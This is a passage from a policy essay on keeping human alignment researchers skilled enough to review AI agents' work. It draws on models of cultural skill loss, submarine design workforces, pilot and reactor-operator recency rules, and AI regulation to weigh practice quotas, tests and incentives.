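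Training only a handful of successors might not be enough. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that top experts are a minority of all trained researchers and that research taste is hard to teach. If one trained researcher in 20, instead of one in two, were good enough to join the cadre, replacing 1.5 experts a year would require 30 newly trained researchers a year, which means having 150 people in a five-year program. A company could hire some of these researchers from universities and other laboratories, but it couldn't count on this if those institutions were giving their own beginners' work to AI.

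### Can a group be too small to keep a skill?

In a model from anthropology, hard skills can die out in a small group even if every generation tries to learn them. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses the model to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost some of their more complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago.

In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. But their results also vary, because people make different mistakes and sometimes stumble on improvements. The parameter β measures this variation. In a larger group, it is more likely that at least one learner will surpass the person they copied, and the next generation then copies that learner. The average change in skill per generation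 is

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which appears because Henrich assumes that learners' results follow a particular skewed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The group keeps or improves its skill if the change is at least zero, which requires N to be no smaller than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For example, if α is 4 and β is 1, the critical number is about 31. A group of 100 gains 1.2 units of skill per generation, while a group of ten loses 1.1. For an easier skill with an α of 2, the critical number is about four, so the group of ten improves.

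A small group can get better at easy tasks while losing the ability to do difficult ones. Henrich sees this pattern in Tasmania, where he estimates that about 800 people could learn a given skill from one another. Their stone tools improved slightly, but bone tools disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. The tutorial *Demography and cultural gain / loss* suggests that the principle applies wherever hard-to-learn skills depend on the size of the group. By analogy, a small group of alignment researchers might keep running standard tests well while getting worse at judging unusual evidence.

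*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that the result depends on the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In simulations where learners copied only a parent or the most common behavior, larger groups were not more skilled. The paper also disputes the Tasmanian evidence, on the grounds that the bone points Tasmanians stopped making were easier to make than the baskets and bark canoes they continued to make. It identifies eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation for complex culture, and only two of them supported the predicted link.

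Two of their objections apply directly to a small group of experts. People can make up for the loss of gifted colleagues by practising more, which the model doesn't account for. And when people specialize, a society can maintain more complex skills even though fewer people learn each one.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census may not show, and that laboratory experiments with groups of different sizes support the model. They added that Henrich had already allowed for learning from parents in his original paper. If people copy the best person only some of the time, skill changes more slowly, but the critical number of people stays the same.

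Whether reviewers learn the way the model assumes matters more for a small group of experts than the dispute over prehistory. New reviewers probably seek out the best people to copy, but they can also learn from their own experiments, which in the model would lower α and so reduce the number of people needed. Hands-on research with quick feedback could therefore let a small group keep a skill it would lose if its members learned only by imitation.

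Nobody has measured α or β for research review, so a laboratory can't use the formula to calculate how many experts to keep. The formula does give a reason to let them share methods and mistakes with people elsewhere. Ten experts who regularly learn from 300 outside colleagues belong to a group of 310. If commercial secrecy means they can discuss their work only with each other, their group is ten, which could be too small even if the field as a whole is large enough.

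### How many people submarine designers need

Submarine design provides more practical estimates of how small an expert team can be. It requires experience that people can't get in other jobs, and years can pass without a new submarine to design. In *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005), RAND estimated that Britain needed a permanent core of about 200 designers, engineers and draughtsmen, which could grow to about 750 at the peak of a new design. Some specialties needed only a few people and others about two dozen, with a mix of senior, mid-level and junior staff in each. It takes 10 to 15 years to develop someone who can lead a whole design. RAND put the cost of supporting the core between designs at roughly £15 million a year, or £75,000 per person.

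RAND's American study simulated a gap between design projects at two shipyards. The cheapest option was to keep about 800 designers and engineers if the first yard did the next design, or 1,050 if the second did. If the yards kept only the people they needed for other work, a 15-year design would take about three years longer at the first yard and seven years longer at the second. Keeping the extra staff would cut total labor costs by 10% at the first yard and 36% at the second.

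These figures show the cheapest way to rebuild a large workforce, not the minimum number of people needed to preserve the skills. The workforce data also came from the shipyards, which would have benefited from funding for extra staff.

Britain's Astute submarine program shows the risk of letting a core of experts shrink too far. The first Astute was planned for 16 years after the first submarine of the previous class, whereas earlier classes were eight to ten years apart. The Ministry of Defence had also let its own design expertise dwindle while shifting responsibility to private industry. By 2005, the program was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget. RAND plausibly attributes the trouble partly to lost skill, but the change in responsibility could have caused problems even if nobody had left.

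Paying a core to stay is not enough if its members have nothing suitable to do. The British study considered having them work on early concepts for future submarines, but found that this would occupy only 25 to 50 people. Designers whose plans are never built also can't learn from construction whether the design was any good. The American study recommended considering an early start on the next submarine, with the work spread over 20 years instead of 15. The summary by Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, explains that the yards would then need no extra staff to keep costs down, because the existing designers would have real work. But the design might be out of date by the time the first submarine was launched.

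An alignment cadre should likewise spend much of its time on research whose results can surprise it. The method behind the submarine numbers might carry over to alignment research, though the numbers themselves don't. A laboratory could list the specialties it needs and decide how many people each one requires at each level of experience. If it needed six specialties, with one senior, one mid-career and one junior person in each, the cadre would have 18 members. RAND's American study adds that some skills deserve extra protection, including those that people can't learn in other industries and the roughly 10% of technical skills that take ten years on the job to develop.

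### When a cadre could be enough

A small group of experts is most likely to be enough for release decisions, because a company can limit the evidence that each decision depends on. If a decision relies on 40 studies and three experts review each one, ten experts could complete the 120 reviews in six weeks. They would cover every study that directly supports the decision, whereas random checks over the same six weeks would cover only 120 of 6,000 outputs. The experts would also need time to trace doubtful results back to earlier work, since a study that looks sound may depend on data or code that nobody has checked.

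A small group of experts can work only if the company is willing to wait for their reviews. At least one of the three readers should come from outside, and all three should judge each study independently. The experts also need to keep running their own experiments, and the company has to train their successors years in advance. Adding 15 trainees to the ten experts makes a group of 25. The trainees could do much of the hands-on research and bring odd results to the experts, though other staff would still need enough skill to recognize a result worth reporting.

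More experts would help if the existing ones were good but overworked, or if a specialty depended on one person. They would not help with a mistake that the whole field makes, because the new experts would make it too. If agents began to rely on arguments that no human could follow, a hundred reviewers would be no better than ten. Adding experts would also not help much if nobody ever learned which approved studies were wrong. In these cases the company would do better to spend the money on experiments that could prove its experts wrong, and to delay the release until it has the results.

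## Rules and incentives that protect practice time

A company loses time immediately when it delays a release or lets its reviewers spend a day a week practising. The benefit comes only when a reviewer catches a serious mistake they would otherwise have missed, which may not happen for years. Practice time is therefore easy to cut, and a company that protects it may fall behind one that doesn't. Airline and nuclear regulators have faced the same problem and tried both binding rules and advice.

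### What practice costs

A manager might cut practice because it takes time from other work every week and rarely makes a visible difference. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a seriously flawed study supports a release, and that practice raises the reviewers' chance of catching the flaw from 30% to 60%. Practice then makes a difference in 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%, of years. A manager who stays for three years has less than a 2% chance of seeing that happen.

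On these numbers, a year of practice is worth its cost if the mistake would do at least 167 times that much harm. A dangerous model could easily do that much harm, but mostly to people outside the company. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, practice would be worth it to the company only if the total harm were at least 1,667 times the cost.

Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause would narrow this gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is not enough on its own. It would also do little to protect practice time unless a court could tell that a reviewer missed a flaw because they lacked practice.

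The amount of review work lost to practice depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose they can check 100 studies a month if they do nothing else, and 80 if they practise for 20% of their time.

| Studies ready for review each month | Checked without practice | Checked with practice | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| 90 | 90 | 80 | 11% |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | None |

If 120 studies are waiting, review is the slowest step, and practice time extends ten months of work to 12.5 unless the laboratory hires 25% more reviewers. If only 70 are waiting, something else is limiting the research, such as a shortage of computing power, and reviewers can practise when they would otherwise be idle.

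Human review of code had become the slowest step at Anthropic by June 2026, so some laboratories may lose close to the full 20%. The loss would be smaller if practice also produced something useful, as it does when a researcher reproduces an important result by hand. But as agents get faster, more studies will wait for review, so the loss from practice will be greatest when reviewers have the fewest everyday chances to keep their skills.

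### Two companies and a common rule

Competition makes practice harder to protect. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if neither practises. Practice costs a company 1 in staff time. It also makes an accident less likely, which is worth 1 to each company, because an accident at either would hurt them both. But if only one company practises, it releases its models later and loses 3 in sales to its rival. The table shows what each company earns, first without a rule and then with a penalty of 4 for skipping practice.

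| Who practises | A, no rule | B, no rule | A, with penalty | B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Only A | 7 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Only B | 14 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Without a rule, company A earns more by skipping practice whatever B does. It earns 14 instead of 11 if B practises, and 10 instead of 7 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both skip practice and earn 10, although each would earn 11 if both practised. With the penalty, A earns more by practising whatever B does.

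In this example, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed 3, the sales at stake. If a regulator catches half of the violations, the penalty must exceed 6. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed 30. A rule that nobody checks doesn't change the companies' incentives, and a rival in a country without the rule keeps its advantage.

Anthropic's recent behavior fits this pattern. It has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, but Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A company that fears losing ground has reason to accept a short delay on its own and ask the government to require a longer one of every company.

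Good practices can also spread without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Amodei reports that those companies then take more interest in the practices. The company in the example would practise without any rule if protected practice time attracted staff or customers worth more than 3 to it. Mowshowitz likes the approach but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to fit in. Nobody appears to have tested whether protected practice time attracts researchers.

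### Rules for pilots and reactor operators

A recency requirement lets license holders perform a task only if they have done it within a set period. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule requires US airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. They may do all three in an approved simulator.

A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more take-offs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, an experienced pilot who assesses others. One take-off has to include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing has to follow an instrument approach to the lowest limit the airline may use. The check pilot can ask for more maneuvers, and must then certify that the pilot is proficient. Relief pilots on international flights routinely regain their landing rights in a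 simulator, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*.

Three landings are easy to count, but they show little about a pilot's skill. The rule doesn't mention automation, so a pilot can satisfy it while using the autopilot for most of each flight. Casner's pilots presumably met the requirement, yet nearly all made navigation errors without the computer.

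Nuclear reactor operators have to do much more to keep an active license. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires them to work at least 56 hours of shifts each quarter. Before returning to duty, an operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. At reactors that don't generate power, operators need only four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours to return.

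Operators could spend most of those shifts watching automatic systems, but their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also requires tests and specific practice. *Operators' Licenses* (1987), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators to pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training program, which can last no more than two years. The standard program lists 27 operations and faults. Operators must practise 12 of these every year and the rest every two years, except any that don't apply to their plant. The list includes a loss of coolant and a malfunction of an automatic control system, and operators can practise in a simulator. Plants usually run the tests themselves, but the commission approves the program, can inspect the examinations and can give its own.

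This combination suits research review better than the pilots' rule, because a laboratory could also require regular hands-on work and test people on rare problems. However, it would need to change the rule that gives senior operators credit for the listed operations when they direct someone else who performs them. Under the same rule, alignment researchers who only directed AI agents could count that as practice.

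Neither set of rules includes evidence for its numbers. Three landings or 56 hours of shifts may be too few to preserve a skill, or more than necessary. A laboratory that copied the rules would need to test its own reviewers to find out.

### Advice that nobody checked

US regulators have relied on advice to promote hand-flying during ordinary flights. After an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors, the FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for example when they weren't busy.

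A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), already contained much of the advice in the 2022 circular, including the warning against setting quotas without scientific evidence. It also advised airlines against blanket rules, such as a ban on flying by hand at night.

Neither alert was binding, so the FAA only recommended hand-flying on ordinary flights. By 2017, however, it had added several hand-flown maneuvers to the training that airlines must provide, including arrivals, departures and flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

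In a 2016 audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

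The FAA also hadn't determined whether its 2013 alert had led to more hand-flying. Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, which sounded like the FAA's advice, but the airline's managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments. An AI company could similarly prevent practice by allowing it only in quiet weeks, if it never has quiet weeks.

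The audit also exposed a weakness in the pilots' tests. The rules allowed pilots to use the autopilot for many maneuvers, and a pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the risk of making a mistake. A reviewer who could use AI in a test would have the same incentive, so seeded-error tests have to exclude AI.

Monitoring the automation got even less attention. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors read specifically mentioned monitoring, and FAA inspectors didn't know how to assess it beyond listening to what pilots called out. The inspector general asked for measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate monitoring. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. Regulators evidently found monitoring harder to test than landing an aircraft,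 and it is the part of a pilot's job most like reviewing an AI agent's work.

The audit is ten years old, so it can't show how well the FAA oversees hand-flying today. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that airline policies in Europe still varied widely in June 2025. Some airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch automation off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommended hand-flying practice but decided the problem didn't justify a binding directive.

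Laboratories could measure practice more easily than most of those airlines did, because laboratory computers can record when someone uses an AI agent. Such records wouldn't include a researcher's use of a chatbot on a personal phone. They also wouldn't help if nobody analysed them, as was the case at most of the airlines in the audit.

### What AI laws require of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing. Under Article 14, companies that build these systems must make it possible for people to understand, override and stop them. The companies must also enable overseers to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act divides responsibility for this tendency unevenly between the companies that build a system and the organizations that use it,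 and that the duty is hard to enforce. Ordinary compliance tests also can't easily check whether oversight is effective, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

The Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two such people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Neither provision requires overseers to practise without AI or to pass a test.

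A separate duty on "AI literacy" became weaker in July 2026. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough of it. They must now take measures to support its development but don't have to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that a strict duty wouldn't suit every organization and would burden smaller ones most. The amendment didn't change the wording of the oversight duties but postponed them to December 2027 for many high-risk systems and August 2028 for those in regulated products.

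Even a strict AI literacy duty would not have ensured that people could review research. The legal definition, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. A researcher could have that knowledge and still be unable to find a flaw in an experiment.

Most alignment research also falls outside the Act. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing on models before they go on the market. The literacy duty may still cover staff who use a commercially released model as a research agent, but it sets no standard for them to meet.

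Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None of the three appears to require a company's own reviewers to keep practising or prove their skill.

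Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Outside auditors may notice what a company's own staff overlook. But they can lose their skills too, especially if they rely on the same AI tools.

Amodei's November proposals have a similar gap. The five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower progress at the frontier. None covers whether the people doing this work have kept their skills. Lawmakers could cover this with little effort by requiring each risk assessment to name the people who judged the evidence and to state when they last ran an experiment themselves and how their team did on tests taken without AI.

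The proposed 60-to-90-day wait could also weaken the incentive to cancel practice, because canceling it wouldn't let a company start using the new model for AI development any sooner. But those weeks might be the busiest for the people reviewing the model, so a company would still have to set time aside for practice.

### Rewarding people for understanding their work

Conferences and employers can act without waiting for a law. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author can submit at most five papers, all of them public and under the author's name. Every paper needs a video of an author explaining the work, according to the program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Authors and reviewers may use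 AI.

Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit, from about 800 at each of the two previous editions to 1,665 on the conference's public list in November 2026. There might have been even more without it. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take nearly 280 hours, so reviewers may skip many.

Making a video gives authors a reason to learn what is in their paper, but they could read out an explanation that an AI wrote. Unexpected questions are harder to prepare for. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their papers. The group also wants committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, in addition to any earlier works. Candidates would then benefit more from understanding three papers well than from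 producing 20 with AI.

An alignment team could follow this advice when it hires or promotes people. It could ask candidates to defend three studies and then find the flaw in another they haven't seen, without AI. Students who expect such an interview have a reason to do some of the work themselves, which could help prevent never-skilling. It would do less to prevent deskilling, because people who already have the job have little reason to prepare for an interview unless promotion depends on a similar one. Neither the conference rules nor the hiring advice has been in place long enough to show whether it makes people better at judging research.

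### Choosing among the instruments

The table compares five ways to protect practice or reward skill. Its entries are judgments based on the cases above, since nobody appears to have tried these measures on alignment researchers and compared the results.

| Instrument | Main cost | How people could game it | How hard it is to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours quota | A fifth of each researcher's time under the sample schedule | Choose easy tasks or use AI secretly | Hours are easy to count, but learning isn't |
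| Proficiency test | Preparing new cases and checking the answers | Rehearse familiar flaws | Fairly easy if an outsider runs the test without AI |
| Funding for practice | The funder pays for staff time | Use the money to replace existing spending | Conditions bind only those who accept the money |
| Hiring and promotion criteria | A few hours of questions per person | Prepare answers with AI | Easy for an employer, hard for a regulator |
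| Disclosure | Keeping and publishing records | Publish only flattering figures | Requires an auditor who can see the records |

A test can show whether people are learning from the practice time a quota protects, but without the quota they may have no time to improve. Reactor operators have both, and the same combination makes most sense for the people whose approval a company needs before it releases a model. For ten people, the schedule of 104 hours per quarter would take as much time as two full-time jobs.

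For example, a company could let someone approve release evidence only if, in the past quarter, they had reproduced one result by hand and judged six past studies without AI. These numbers come from the sample schedule and are also guesses. Anyone who fell behind would work under a colleague until they caught up. Because individual test scores depend so much on luck, one low score should lead to more practice rather than dismissal.

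Funding would help most at universities and nonprofits, where a lack of money may be preventing practice. For the two companies in the payoff example, a subsidy of more than 3 for practising would work as well as the penalty, but taxpayers or donors would be paying wealthy companies to keep their own staff skilled.

Disclosure is the weakest of the five on its own, because it changes a company's choice only if customers, recruits or regulators react to what they learn. It is still a sensible first step because it costs little and would give regulators the kind of information the FAA lacked when it tried to encourage hand-flying.

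### The danger of slowing safety research

Practice could do harm if it takes researchers away from urgent safety work. Suppose a team can review 100 studies a year without practice or 80 with it, and that a tenth of the studies are flawed. Suppose also that practice raises the share of flawed studies that reviewers catch from 30% to 60%, and that they never reject a sound study. With practice, the team approves 72 sound studies instead of 90, and 3.2 flawed ones instead of 7. It gives up 18 sound results to avoid 3.8 flawed ones, which is worthwhile if a flawed result does more harm than about five sound ones do good.

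If reviewers would still catch 50% of flaws without practice, a flawed result would have to do ten times as much harm as a sound one does good. Flawed evidence that a model is safe to release could easily be that harmful, but a mistaken result in early exploratory work usually isn't. That is another reason to start with the people who approve releases. The objection is also stronger for research with a reliable automatic score, where human judgment adds less.

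If a company will release its model on a fixed day, every hour of practice reduces the safety work it can finish before then, but if it waits until the reviewers are done, practice delays the release instead. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that the work of preventing risks has time to keep up. A practice rule tied to release approval would give that work time, since a company couldn't release a model until qualified reviewers had finished.

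The objection is strongest when the danger comes from someone else's model, because a company that delays its own release may gain no time. It might then be right to suspend practice for a few weeks. In the earlier practice model, a researcher would lose about 8% of their skill after four weeks without hands-on work if forgetting is slow, and about a third if it is fast. A rule could allow suspensions but limit their length and require supervised work afterward, which reactor operators must do when they work too few shifts. The company should also have to report each suspension to an outside auditor, because any release deadline can feel like an emergency to the people trying to meet it.
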